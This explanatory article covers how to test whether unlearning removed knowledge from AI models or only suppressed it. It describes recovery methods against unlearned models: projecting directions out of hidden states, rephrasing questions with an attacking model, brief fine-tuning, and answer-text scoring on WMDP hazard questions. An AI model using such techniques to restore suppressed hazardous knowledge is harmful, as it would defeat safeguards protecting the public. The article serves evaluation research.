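# How to tell whether an intervention removed knowledge from an AI model or only blocked its output

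## What an intervention can change: the output, the hidden state or the stored knowledge

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove chosen knowledge or abilities while the rest of the model keeps working. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of unlearning methods for language models, traces much of the demand to law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to request the deletion of their personal data, and copyright holders have gone to court over training text. Safety is another motive, because knowledge that helps a researcher make a vaccine can also help someone make a pathogen. Training a new model without the unwanted material would be the cleanest remedy, but repeating this for every request costs far too much for a large model, so developers look for cheaper ways to change the existing one.

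Suppose a developer changes a model that used to answer questions about one virus correctly, and the model now replies to each of them that it does not know. The developer announces that the knowledge is gone, but the replies alone do not show this, because different internal states can produce them. The model may still compute the right answer but not output it. Its computation may be disrupted so that it cannot use information it still stores. Or the information may be absent. A user who types ordinary questions sees the same replies in every case, but someone with more patience or a copy of the model may see a difference.

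### From text to hidden states to words

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text and adds its result to the vector at every position. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state, and in a large model it has thousands of coordinates. At the end of the stack the model multiplies the last hidden state h by a matrix W to get one score for every token in its vocabulary, z = Wh. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

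p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model picks a next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

The entries of W, and the corresponding numbers inside the layers, are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. A hidden state exists only while the model processes one text. The weights store knowledge about the virus all the time, but a hidden state carries some of it only when the text makes it relevant.

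The target is the knowledge or capability that the developer wants to remove. Developers specify it through a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, write the aim as

U(D, D_f, A(D)) → M ≈ A(D \ D_f)

Here D is the training data, D_f the forget set and A the training procedure. The unlearning method U takes the trained model and should return a model M close to one trained without the forget set. However, the forget set is usually only a sample of what the method is meant to remove. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that methods for removing a whole behaviour work from a small number of demonstrations and must generalise well beyond them, which makes success hard even to define.

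A readout is any procedure that turns a model's behaviour or hidden state into a score for the target. Examples include grading written answers and comparing the probabilities that the model gives to four options. A probe is a readout that uses a small separate model, trained to predict the target from hidden states. The matrix W, through which the model produces text, is also a readout, but not necessarily the best one.

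### Four kinds of change

Output gating stops the model from expressing the target knowledge, but the hidden states still carry it. State disruption disturbs the hidden states so that the rest of the model cannot use the knowledge, although a tester can still recover it. After representation removal, the hidden states no longer carry the knowledge in any form that the tests can recover. Removal from the weights is stronger still, because the parameters no longer store the knowledge and the model would have to learn it again.

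A toy model shows the differences exactly. It answers questions whose right answer is either "plus" or "minus", each half the time. The first coordinate of its hidden state is +2 when the right answer is plus and −2 when it is minus, and no other coordinate carries this information. The model answers "plus" if the first coordinate is above zero and "minus" if it is below.

The developer gates the output by changing the last step to always print "plus", regardless of the coordinate. The hidden state is unchanged, so any other readout of it works as well as before.

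To disrupt the state, the developer adds 10 to the coordinate, so the two values become 12 and 8. Every old readout now gives "plus", including any probe the tester trained before the change. A tester who reuses that probe will wrongly report that the information is gone, since a new threshold at 10 separates the two cases.

The developer removes the information from the state by setting the coordinate to 0 for every question. No readout of that state can then do better than chance, because any function of a constant is constant.

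| Change | State if "plus" is right | State if "minus" is right | Accuracy of the model's output | Accuracy of the best new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 | 100% | 100% |
| Output gating | +2 | −2 | 50% | 100% |
| State disruption | 12 | 8 | 50% | 100% |
| Representation removal | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Even the intervention in the bottom row does not remove the fact from the weights. If the zeroing happens at layer 20, the state at layer 19 may still hold +2 or −2, and the weights that computed it are unchanged. Anyone who can edit the model can recover the fact by deleting the zeroing step.

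Disruption and removal are also hard to tell apart in real interventions. Suppose the developer adds a new random number to the coordinate on each run, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 20. The best threshold then gets about 54% of questions right, which looks like removal on a small test set. But a tester who runs each question 100 times and averages the readings gets about 84% right.

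Siddiqui and five co-authors (2025) studied image classifiers that had to forget particular training examples, the forget set. After unlearning, accuracy on the forget set was around 50%. Further training on only the retain set, which contained none of those examples, raised it to nearly 100%. A model retrained from scratch without the forget set stayed at 50% after the same further training. The unlearned weights evidently still held something that the retrained weights did not.

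### Moving a hidden state without emptying it

Some unlearning methods act directly on hidden states, but this does not necessarily remove the information the states carry. In the toy model, adding 10 moves the coordinate by five times its original size and destroys no information. More generally, if a change keeps different states different, a new readout can first undo the change and then do whatever the old readout did. How far the states have moved is therefore a poor guide to how much information they have lost.

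In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a real network small enough to trace in full. It compresses 16 input features into a hidden state of four numbers and reconstructs all 16 from it, so features have to share directions. In the main case, two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same line. The researchers froze the part of the network that computes the hidden state and trained the rest to stop reconstructing B. They scored the B output by AUROC, the probability that an input containing B gets a higher score than an input without it, where 0.5 is chance. Across 100 such networks, the average after suppression was 0.505. It rose to 0.815 when they restored a single number, the constant added to the output before negative values are set to zero. Recovery was incomplete. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the repaired output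 detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

Deleting the shared direction from the hidden state did bring B down to chance, but it more than doubled the error in reconstructing A. Removing knowledge from a shared representation can damage other knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, so training may favor suppression instead.

The result changed when the researchers let the early part of the network train as fast as the rest. Restoring the constant gave an AUROC of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe of the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. By those two measures B was gone, but in runs where the early part could adapt, more flexible predictors still detected some information about B. Samanta and colleagues warn that a failed probe does not prove the information is absent. Their network is tiny and its features are artificial, so the numbers do not carry over to language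 models. The experiment still shows that very different hidden states can produce the same chance-level output, and that does apply to language models.

The same gap appears in more typical image classifiers. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that accuracy on the forgotten classes quickly drops to zero during unlearning, while probes (simple classifiers trained on the hidden states) keep scoring high. But the forgotten classes are also separable in a model trained only on the retain set, presumably because features learned for other classes also distinguish them. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of failed unlearning until the tester knows how well the same probe scores on a model that was never trained on the target.

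A successful probe does not show that the model can still use what the probe finds. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) objects to much recent auditing work because information may be readable in the hidden features without being usable by the model's original output layer. Conversely, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) cautions that forgetting at the output does not show that the information has left the representation.

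### The main families of intervention

Refusal training trains the model to answer questions about the target with replies such as "I don't know". Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that refusals leave the stored knowledge unchanged, as do the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, lowering log π(y | x), the log-probability of the target text y after the prompt x. It usually includes a second term to maintain performance on the retain set, because the reversed loss alone can ruin the whole model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a related, more stable method that pushes less hard as the ratio of the unwanted text's current probability to its probability under the original model falls. Shankar and colleagues note a limit of such methods. Softmax probabilities must sum to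 one, so any probability the unwanted text loses goes to other text, some of which may be a paraphrase of it.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) steers hidden states off course. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it along with a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The method trains a few layers to minimise

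‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where x_f is text from the forget set, x_r text from the retain set, h₀ the hidden state before unlearning, u a fixed random direction, and c and α constants. The left-hand term pulls every hidden state on forget-set text toward the same point. If it ever reached zero, those states would be identical and would carry nothing, but training stops short of that and differences remain. Li and colleagues reported that linear probes could not recover the knowledge. Later testers, whose work Shankar and colleagues review, projected certain directions out of the hidden states, left every weight alone, and brought accuracy on the biology questions to 64.7%, against 64.4% before unlearning. This is state disruption in a working language model, or something very close to it.

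A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Developers hope that each feature responds to a single recognisable pattern. To make the model unlearn something, they find features that are active on the forget set but rarely on the retain set, and force them to a fixed negative value while the model runs, without changing its original weights.

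Weight editing changes chosen parameters directly. ROME finds the layer where a fact has the most effect on the output and makes a small correction to that layer's weights. MEMIT spreads many such corrections over several layers. Task arithmetic is a coarser method. Developers train a copy of the model on the unwanted task, then subtract a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model's weights.

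Finally, developers can intervene during training. They can filter the material out of the training data or confine what the model learns from it to separable parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with a method called GRAM. GRAM adds a group of neurons for each sensitive subject and freezes the general weights whenever the training text belongs to that subject, so that a developer can later delete that group.

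A method's place in this list does not settle which kind of change it makes. Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or only suppress it, then argue that gradient ascent, the leading method in the removal group, in practice suppresses. One experiment they review used questions about invented authors, some of which the model had to forget, some of which it had to keep, and some of which it had never seen. After unlearning, the hidden states for the kept and never-seen questions were still close together, while those for the forgotten questions formed a cluster far from both. If the model had lost the material, the forgotten questions should have been close to the never-seen ones. The model had in effect learned to detect the forgotten subject, and its answers to ordinary questions also got worse when the researchers mixed a forgotten question into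 them.

### A three-level scheme and its verdict

Shankar and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to mid-2026, classify outcomes by depth. Behavioural suppression means the model no longer produces the target material under standard prompts, though its weights may still hold it. Representation-level attenuation means the material has less influence on the model's internal representations, but may still be partly recoverable. True forgetting means the model is equivalent, in both outputs and representations, to one trained from scratch without the forget set.

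The scheme is useful for ranking methods but too coarse for diagnosis. Output gating belongs under behavioural suppression, but state disruption doesn't fit clearly into any category. In the toy model, after the developer added 10, a probe trained before the change would show heavy attenuation, while one trained afterwards would show none. True forgetting also combines the hidden states and the weights into one category, although a developer can clear a hidden state and leave the weights that computed it in place.

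The survey concludes that no method it reviews reliably achieves true forgetting. It classifies gradient ascent, NPO, ROME and MEMIT as behavioural suppression. Methods that estimate how individual training examples shaped the weights, and try to reverse that influence, sometimes achieve partial attenuation. These classifications are the survey's judgements from published results rather than measurements on a common test, and retraining a large language model for each comparison is too expensive. The conclusion that no method reliably achieves true forgetting is still well supported, because one successful recovery refutes a claim of removal and the literature reports many such recoveries.

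Early evidence suggests that methods that act during training remove knowledge more thoroughly than unlearning applied afterwards. Anthropic reports that deleting a GRAM module removed a capability about as well as filtering the relevant data out of the training set, and that an attacker who retrained on a little of that data regained the capability no more easily than after filtering. After a post-training unlearning method, a small amount of fine-tuning restored the capability. The models had at most 5 billion parameters, and the evaluations measured next-word prediction, not performance on practical tasks.

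Suppression is sometimes enough. Shankar and colleagues consider it an adequate defence against ordinary users getting a model to print copyrighted text, but they call for true forgetting when someone who may have the weights could recover hazardous knowledge. Evidence that knowledge was suppressed does not show that it was removed.

### Four questions about behaviour

The evidence is most often a set of direct questions with graded replies. This tests for the knowledge in only one way, often the same way the intervention trained the model to fail. A tester without access to the hidden states can still test for it in other ways, using four behavioural measures.

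| Measure | What the tester asks |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Does the model prefer the correct item when it appears beside alternatives? |
| Existence | Does the model judge that the target exists or is present, while rejecting invented or absent items? |
| Reasoning | Does the model reach answers that depend on the target when the question never names it? |
| Reconstruction | Can the model produce the target again from cues, parts or related knowledge? |

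## Stating the claim and choosing the models to compare

Any of these measures can seem to support a claim if the tester looks at the scores before deciding what would count against it. An evaluation therefore starts with a written statement of the target, the kind of change claimed, the layers or weights the intervention altered, and the result that would refute the claim.

### Writing down the claim

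It is easy to leave unclear what an intervention is meant to remove. A developer whose forget set is forty documents about a virus may want the model to behave as if it had never trained on them, or may want it to know nothing about the virus. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls the first aim "untraining" and notes that most existing algorithms were originally built for it. The aim also determines which model to compare against. A model retrained without the forty documents may still know a good deal about the virus from other texts, so it is the right reference for untraining but not for a claim that the whole subject is gone.

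The change may be output gating, state disruption, representation removal or removal from the weights, and the training method hints at which to expect. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, treat rejection-based unlearning as a separate family of methods. A developer who used such a method and claims removal from the weights is claiming much more than the training was meant to achieve.

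The list of altered layers and weights shows the tester where to look. *Erased, but Not Gone* leaves one method, POUR-P, out of its layer-by-layer comparison because POUR-P projects only the last hidden state. The earlier layers are unchanged, so using POUR-P is no basis for claiming that they lost information.

The evidence that would refute the claim depends on the kind of claim. A claim of output gating alone covers only the model's answers, so only those answers can refute it. A claim of representation removal fails if any readout of the hidden states scores reliably above the reference model. A claim of removal from the weights fails on the same evidence, and also if brief further training restores the target faster than it would produce it in the reference model. The statement of the claim should give numbers, for example: "The claim fails if a newly trained probe at any layer from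 10 to 30 scores above the best of five reference models on these 300 questions."

### Fixing the items and thresholds

The tester then fixes the questions, exact prompts, scoring rule and pass mark before scoring the unlearned model. The best basis for the pass mark is a set of models whose state the tester already knows.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built such a set from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They trained 30 models on the target facts, varying the format (biographies, questions and answers, paraphrases), and 30 more on similar text without those facts. For each of 12 metrics, they computed the AUROC between the two groups and chose the threshold that correctly classified the most models. ROUGE, a common metric that counts word overlap with the correct answer, reached an AUROC of only 0.79. A model can raise its ROUGE score by repeating words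 in the answer that are unrelated to the fact.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeats the exercise with 13 metrics on a model that takes both images and text. Scores on fill-in-the-blank and classification tests stayed largely stable when the researchers compressed or retrained the models. But that stability is of little use on its own, because the tests were relatively poor at separating models that had learned the target from models that had not.

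### The comparison models

| Comparison | Explanation that it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The original model | The model already failed this test before the intervention |
| A reference model that never learned the target | Guessing, inference or general ability produces the remaining score |
| A model trained only to refuse | The test cannot detect knowledge that a model holds but does not express |
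| A random intervention of equal size | Any disturbance this large would have lowered the score |

The original model is the easiest comparison model to obtain and the one testers most often rely on alone. Comparing against it shows how much the intervention changed the model, but not whether the changed model resembles one that never learned the target.

A reference model is harder to get. If the target entered during fine-tuning, the tester can go back to the released base model and repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set. If it entered during pretraining, this does not work, and the tester may have to use a similar model trained on filtered data and report how it differs. The reference model must also go through the same test, with the same prompts and extra training. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that evaluations often inject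 information into the model, which makes it hard to separate what the model already knew from what the test supplied. A hint that gives away half the answer will help the reference model too, so the tester can use that model's score to estimate how much the hint helped.

To make the refusal-only model, the tester fine-tunes the original to answer the target questions with stock replies. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark of invented authors that much of this literature uses, lists suitable replies, such as "I'm not sure" and "I haven't learned about that topic". The resulting model is a known case of output gating, or close to one, since fine-tuning does change some weights. If a probe finds the target in the original but not in the refusal-only model, the probe is probably too weak for its failure on the unlearned model to be evidence of removal. A cleaner version leaves the original model unchanged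 and uses a separate filter to replace its replies, so the hidden states are identical to the original's.

The random intervention has to match the real one in form. If the real intervention changes a weight matrix, the tester draws a random matrix and scales it to the same overall size as that change. If it adds a vector to the hidden states, the tester adds a random vector of the same length. Random changes often damage a network less than targeted changes of the same size, so it helps to add a second random control, scaled up until it lowers accuracy on the retain set as much as the real intervention did.

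### Ten retrained models as the yardstick

The comparison needs more than one reference model, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points will not have identical hidden states. An unlearned model should not fail for differing from a reference model only as much as the reference models differ from each other.

*Erased, but Not Gone* deals with this by training ten models for comparison. Its main experiment tried to make an image classifier (ResNet-18) forget airplanes, one of the ten classes it had learned from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The researchers retrained ten models without airplanes and kept an eleventh aside as a check on the method. They then applied seven unlearning methods to the original model. The ten retrainings took just under one hour on a single A100 processor, which is a short time for a benchmark of this size.

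Five of the seven methods brought the model's accuracy on airplanes to exactly zero, and a sixth brought it to 0.02%. A short proof in the paper shows why these scores cannot establish whether the knowledge was removed. If some nonzero vector v satisfies Wv = 0, then adding v to the hidden state of every airplane leaves all the output scores unchanged, because W(h + v) = Wh, yet a readout that measures the hidden state along v can pick out the airplanes. Such vectors must exist when a hidden state has hundreds of coordinates and the model has ten outputs. They usually do not exist at the last layer of a language model, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates. For language models, the argument therefore applies to earlier layers and to tests that measure only a few outputs.

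The paper's main alignment measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the hidden states of two models for the same n images, one image per row, after subtracting the average of each column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

XXᵀ is an n-by-n table of how similar the first model's hidden states are for each pair of images. CKA compares that table with the second model's, so it works even though the two networks use their coordinates differently. A value of 1 means the tables match up to scale.

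On airplanes, the retrained model held back as a check had an average similarity of 0.800 to the other ten, while the original model scored 0.580. The model produced by SCRUB, an unlearning method, had 0% accuracy on airplanes and 99% on everything else, but it scored 0.517, so by this measure it was further from the retrained models than the original was. Three other unlearning methods also produced models that were further away than the original.

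A directional measure takes the average change in hidden states from the original model to the unlearned one and computes its cosine similarity with the average change from the original to a retrained model. For SCRUB, this was 0.925 on airplanes, which is close to retraining, but −0.280 on the classes it was supposed to keep. On those classes, the cosine similarity between the changes in different retrained models was about 0.54.

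The subspace measure splits each hidden state into the part along the direction in which retraining moved the airplanes and the part at right angles to it, then computes CKA separately for each. All seven methods matched retraining less well along that direction than at right angles to it. But any single direction out of hundreds may give a low CKA, so the researchers repeated the calculation for 100 random directions and for 45 directions running from one retrained model to another. The two POUR methods still stood out against both sets. SSD, another of the seven, fell near the middle of the random directions, so its weaker match was not specific to the retraining direction.

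The researchers resampled the ten retrained models 10,000 times and counted how often a method fell outside their range. They called a mismatch detected if this happened in at least 95% of resamples, reported no signature if it happened in 5% or fewer, and called anything in between inconclusive. The retrained model held back as a check passed five of the six diagnostics and was inconclusive on the other. POUR-P failed four and was inconclusive on two, and every other unlearning method failed all six.

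Those verdicts show that the unlearned models differ from retrained ones, but not that they still contain knowledge of what an airplane looks like. UNSIR had the lowest CKA of all, 0.017, and its accuracy on the retained classes was only 27.55%. It had damaged the model so badly that the model would differ greatly from any reference. To find out whether the target knowledge survived, the tester needs a score for that knowledge itself.

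### The residual score

Let s be the score on one measure. The residual score is

R = (s_after − s_ref) / (s_before − s_ref)

where s_before belongs to the original model, s_after to the model after the intervention and s_ref to the reference model. R is 1 if the original's whole advantage over the reference survives and 0 if none does. A negative value means that the unlearned model does worse than one that never learned the target, which often points to refusal or damage.

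The linear probes in *Erased, but Not Gone* show why the choice of floor matters. For each model, the researchers froze the network, trained a new linear layer on all ten classes, including airplanes, and recorded its accuracy on airplanes. The two columns on the right are calculated from those accuracies.

| Model | Own output, airplanes | Own output, other classes | Linear probe, airplanes | R, retrained model as floor | R, chance (10%) as floor |
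|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 98.20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 98.74% | 45.14% | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 98.98% | 46.02% | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.55% | 84.27% | 49.38% | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| UNSIR | 0.00% | 27.55% | 54.18% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| SSD | 0.00% | 97.39% | 70.24% | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.90% | 70.24% | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 97.87% | 74.68% | 0.56 | 0.73 |
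| POUR-P | 0.00% | 98.36% | 83.38% | 0.72 | 0.83 |

If chance is the floor, even the retrained model seems to keep 40% of its knowledge of airplanes, although it saw none when it was trained on this dataset. Features learned for the other classes presumably help the probe here too, and the researchers had also started their networks from weights pretrained on other pictures. If the retrained model's score is the floor, as it should be, SCRUB looks almost perfect and POUR-P keeps most of the original's advantage. But SCRUB is also the method whose CKA fell below the original's, so it matched the reference on the probe but not in geometry.

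Language models have more ways to beat chance without having learned the target. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that facts presumed forgotten can persist because the model can infer them from related facts, and that even related facts the model holds with low confidence can seriously undermine unlearning. A reference model that knows the same related facts can make some of the same inferences, so its score shows how many correct answers those inferences produce.

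An R of 0 therefore means that, on that measure, the intervention worked as well as never teaching the model the target, though the model may still be able to produce the answer. If the concern is a dangerous capability rather than a deletion request, the tester should also report s_after, because matching a reference model that can work out the dangerous answer does not make a model safe.

R becomes unstable when s_before is close to s_ref, because the denominator approaches zero. If the three scores have independent errors of standard size σ, the standard error of R is roughly

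σ / |s_before − s_ref| × √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²)

When σ is 2 percentage points and R is near 0, a gap of 50 points gives an error in R of about 0.06. A gap of 4 points gives an error of about 0.7, which makes R useless.

On CKA for the retained classes, the original scored 0.916, the held-back retrained model 0.926 and SSD 0.897, so R is 2.9. But the paper's retrained models range from 0.914 to 0.936. R is about 2 if s_ref is the top of that range and about −11 if it is the bottom. When the gap between original and reference is no larger than the spread among references, the tester should leave R out and report the raw scores. The measure cannot detect removal in that case, because models that learned the target score about the same on it as models that didn't.

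### Forget quality and its limits

The best-known score that uses a reference model is forget quality, from *TOFU*, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors are invented, no model's pretraining data included them, and a tester can make a reference model by fine-tuning only on the authors whose information should be kept.

The calculation starts with a truth ratio for each question q in the forget set:

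T(q) = [average over wrong answers a′ of P(a′ | q)^(1/|a′|)] / P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

Here a is a paraphrase of the correct answer, |a| is its length in tokens, and the exponents stop long answers from scoring low just for being long. A model that knows the fact gives the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones, so T is small. The tester computes T for every question in both the unlearned and the reference model, then compares the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (*Temper-Then-Tilt*, 2026). The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it to a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. In *TOFU*, models that had never seen the forget data had forget qualities between 0.77 and 0.99 when compared with each other.

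A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference, and a test with few questions can miss large differences. With 40 questions, the size of the benchmark's smallest standard forget set, the two cumulative curves must be about 30 percentage points apart for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With 400 questions, about 10 points is enough.

The result also depends on which wording of the correct answer the tester uses. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a Llama model unlearn 1% of the authors. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best score. The score improved from −20.73 to −5.03 with the benchmark's paraphrases but was −31.05 with the original wording. In the examples they show, the model still repeated the forgotten answers word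 for word. A score of −5.03 is still a clear failure (p ≈ 0.00001), but someone who looked only at the improvement would have reported progress.

Their alternative, FADE, doesn't use fixed answers. It samples replies x to each prompt from both models and adds two averages: log(p_ref(x)/p_un(x)) over the reference model's replies, and log(p_un(x)/p_ref(x)) over the unlearned model's. The sum is zero only if the two models give every reply the same probability. By this measure, many unlearning methods left the model further from the reference than it was before unlearning, much as four methods did in the image experiment. FADE still compares only outputs, so a gate that imitated the reference model's replies on the tested prompts would pass.

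### A good score on one measure and not on another

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how far forget quality can mislead. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 fictional authors and then applied several unlearning methods. In the recovery test, the model had to forget two authors (40 questions). A second language model then rewrote those questions to draw out the forgotten answers, revising the attempts that failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each reply revealed.

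| Method | Forget quality | Replies judged to reveal the answer |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not given | 87.5% |

SimNPO and AltPO are variants of NPO. Three of the four methods have a forget quality above 0.9, about as good as two models that never saw the data, but the judge found the answer in nearly three quarters of their replies. When the researchers simply translated the questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of replies crossed the threshold for a leak, though they scored those replies by word overlap instead of with the judge. The same four models can therefore appear to have forgotten almost all of the data or kept most of it, depending on the measure.

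The recovery rates are hard to interpret because the judge sometimes misclassified replies. It gave each reply a score from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. A person who checked ten replies without seeing the scores agreed with the judge on seven. The judge had counted two plausible but wrong answers as leaks, and had given only 0.190 to a reply that plainly revealed the fact. Failed attempts were also retried, which gave the judge more chances to score a reply too high.

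More seriously, Gupta and colleagues give no recovery rate for a model that never learned the facts. In their showcase example, a model with a forget quality of 0.999 correctly placed the birth of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti in Kuwait City, but a model that had never read his biography might well guess that from his surname. If the reference model's recovery rate were zero, R for NPO would be 72.8/87.5, or 0.83. At a rate of 60%, R would be 0.47, and at 72.8% it would be 0. The study is good evidence that a high forget quality does not determine how a model behaves under other questions, but it cannot show how much knowledge the unlearning left behind. The team could have measured the missing rate with one more run of the same questioning on the reference model, which they needed anyway to calculate forget quality.

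## Testing recognition and existence

A recognition test doesn't need a judge like the one that made Gupta and colleagues' recovery rates hard to interpret, because the tester decides which option is correct before the model answers. It can also detect knowledge that would not appear in an open reply. But the score depends heavily on the wrong options and on how the tester obtains the model's choice.

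### Options that only the target can separate

Suppose the intervention targets knowledge about the hepatitis B virus, and a test question is which organ the virus mainly infects: the liver, lungs, kidneys or heart. "Hepatitis" means inflammation of the liver, so a model never trained on text about the virus could still answer correctly. A better question is who received a Nobel Prize for discovering the virus, with Baruch Blumberg, Renato Dulbecco, Howard Temin and David Baltimore as the options. All four worked on viruses and won the medicine prize within two years of each other, so general knowledge of the field isn't enough to identify Blumberg.

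Wrong options should match the correct one in type, length, precision and subject. If only the correct option mentions viruses, the model can answer a question about viruses by matching topics. A simple check is to show the original model the options without the question. If there are four options and it picks the correct one well above 25% of the time, something in the options reveals the answer.

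A score well below chance is also evidence that a model can still recognize correct answers. On a test of about 2,000 four-option questions, guessing gives a score between 23% and 27% about 95% of the time. A model that scores 15% is avoiding the correct answers, which requires distinguishing them from the wrong ones.

### Scoring a letter or scoring the answer

In letter scoring, the prompt shows the options marked A to D, and the tester compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. In answer-text scoring, the tester leaves out the letters, puts each option in turn after the question, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

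S(a | q) = Σₜ log p(aₜ | q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

The option a with the highest S counts as the model's choice for question q.

A letter score can fall for reasons unrelated to the fact. The model has to work out the answer, find the option that matches it, and output its letter. An intervention that breaks the link between options and letters can lower accuracy to 25% even if the model still gives the correct text the highest probability. Answer-text scoring does not depend on that link. It is also unaffected by changes that shift all the options equally, since lowering every S by 5 leaves the ranking the same.

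Both methods can give different results from grading what the model writes. A model trained to reply "I don't know" puts most of its probability on the word "I", and a grader marks the reply wrong. Comparing the probabilities of only the four letters, or only the four texts, leaves out the refusal and may still show a strong preference for the correct option.

### Length, order and familiar wording

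Without a length correction, answer-text scoring favours short options. Suppose the correct answer has three tokens with probability 0.2 each, and a wrong answer has one token with probability 0.02. Their summed log probabilities are −4.83 and −3.91, so the wrong answer scores higher. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −1.61 and −3.91, which puts the correct answer ahead.

Division can overcorrect. If the first token of a six-token name has probability 0.01 and the other five follow almost automatically, the average is −0.77. That beats a one-token answer with probability 0.4, whose score is −0.92. Another correction subtracts the score that the same text gets after a neutral prompt q₀, such as the word "Answer:":

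S(a | q) − S(a | q₀)

Comparing an answer's score after the question with its score after a neutral prompt measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, so it also corrects for phrases that are common everywhere. If "the heart" scores −1.5 after the neutral prompt and −2.0 after the question, the question made it less likely. If "the liver" goes from −5.0 to −2.5, the question made it much more likely, even though its score after the question is still lower than that of "the heart". The scoring rules can disagree on individual questions, so the tester should report results under the other rules alongside those under the chosen one.

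Letter scoring depends on the order of the options because models are often biased toward certain positions. An unlearned model that always outputs "A" scores 25% on four-option questions if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, which looks like guessing. Evaluators can correct for this bias by asking each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under each letter, and averaging each option's log-probabilities. If option i under letter k has a log-probability of sᵢ + bₖ, where sᵢ depends only on the option and bₖ is the bias toward the letter, averaging adds the same constant to every option, so the options are ranked by sᵢ.

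The wording of test questions matters because an intervention may teach the model to react to the phrasing of the forget set. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested forgetting, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. Because this result combines changed questions with strategic prompts, it does not show how much wording alone contributed.

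Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters forget 100 real people and tested it with open-ended questions in three formats. Before unlearning, the model got 80.3% of plain questions, 80.7% of fill-in-the-blank passages and 82.4% of adversarial prompts right. After unlearning with their own method, the scores were 37.9%, 46.2% and 56.3%. The largest gap between formats grew from about 2 points to about 18. A recognition test should therefore include several phrasings of each question, written by someone who has not seen the forget set, and the correct option should not copy a sentence from that set.

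### The Anthropic Fellows study

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether publicly released unlearned models still hold the facts they were meant to lose. The post, which came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program and appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on 23 November, is mainly about neurons, the individual units inside a layer. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a changed model with the same neuron in the original to look for the mechanism that had lowered the score.

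Anthropic tested 23 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). Li and colleagues introduced the full benchmark, which has 3,668 questions. On the standard test, accuracy fell towards chance while general performance held up. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), says some of the scores for choosing the correct answer letter were close to 25%.

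The researchers then removed the letters and ranked the answer texts by probability. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the correct text still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

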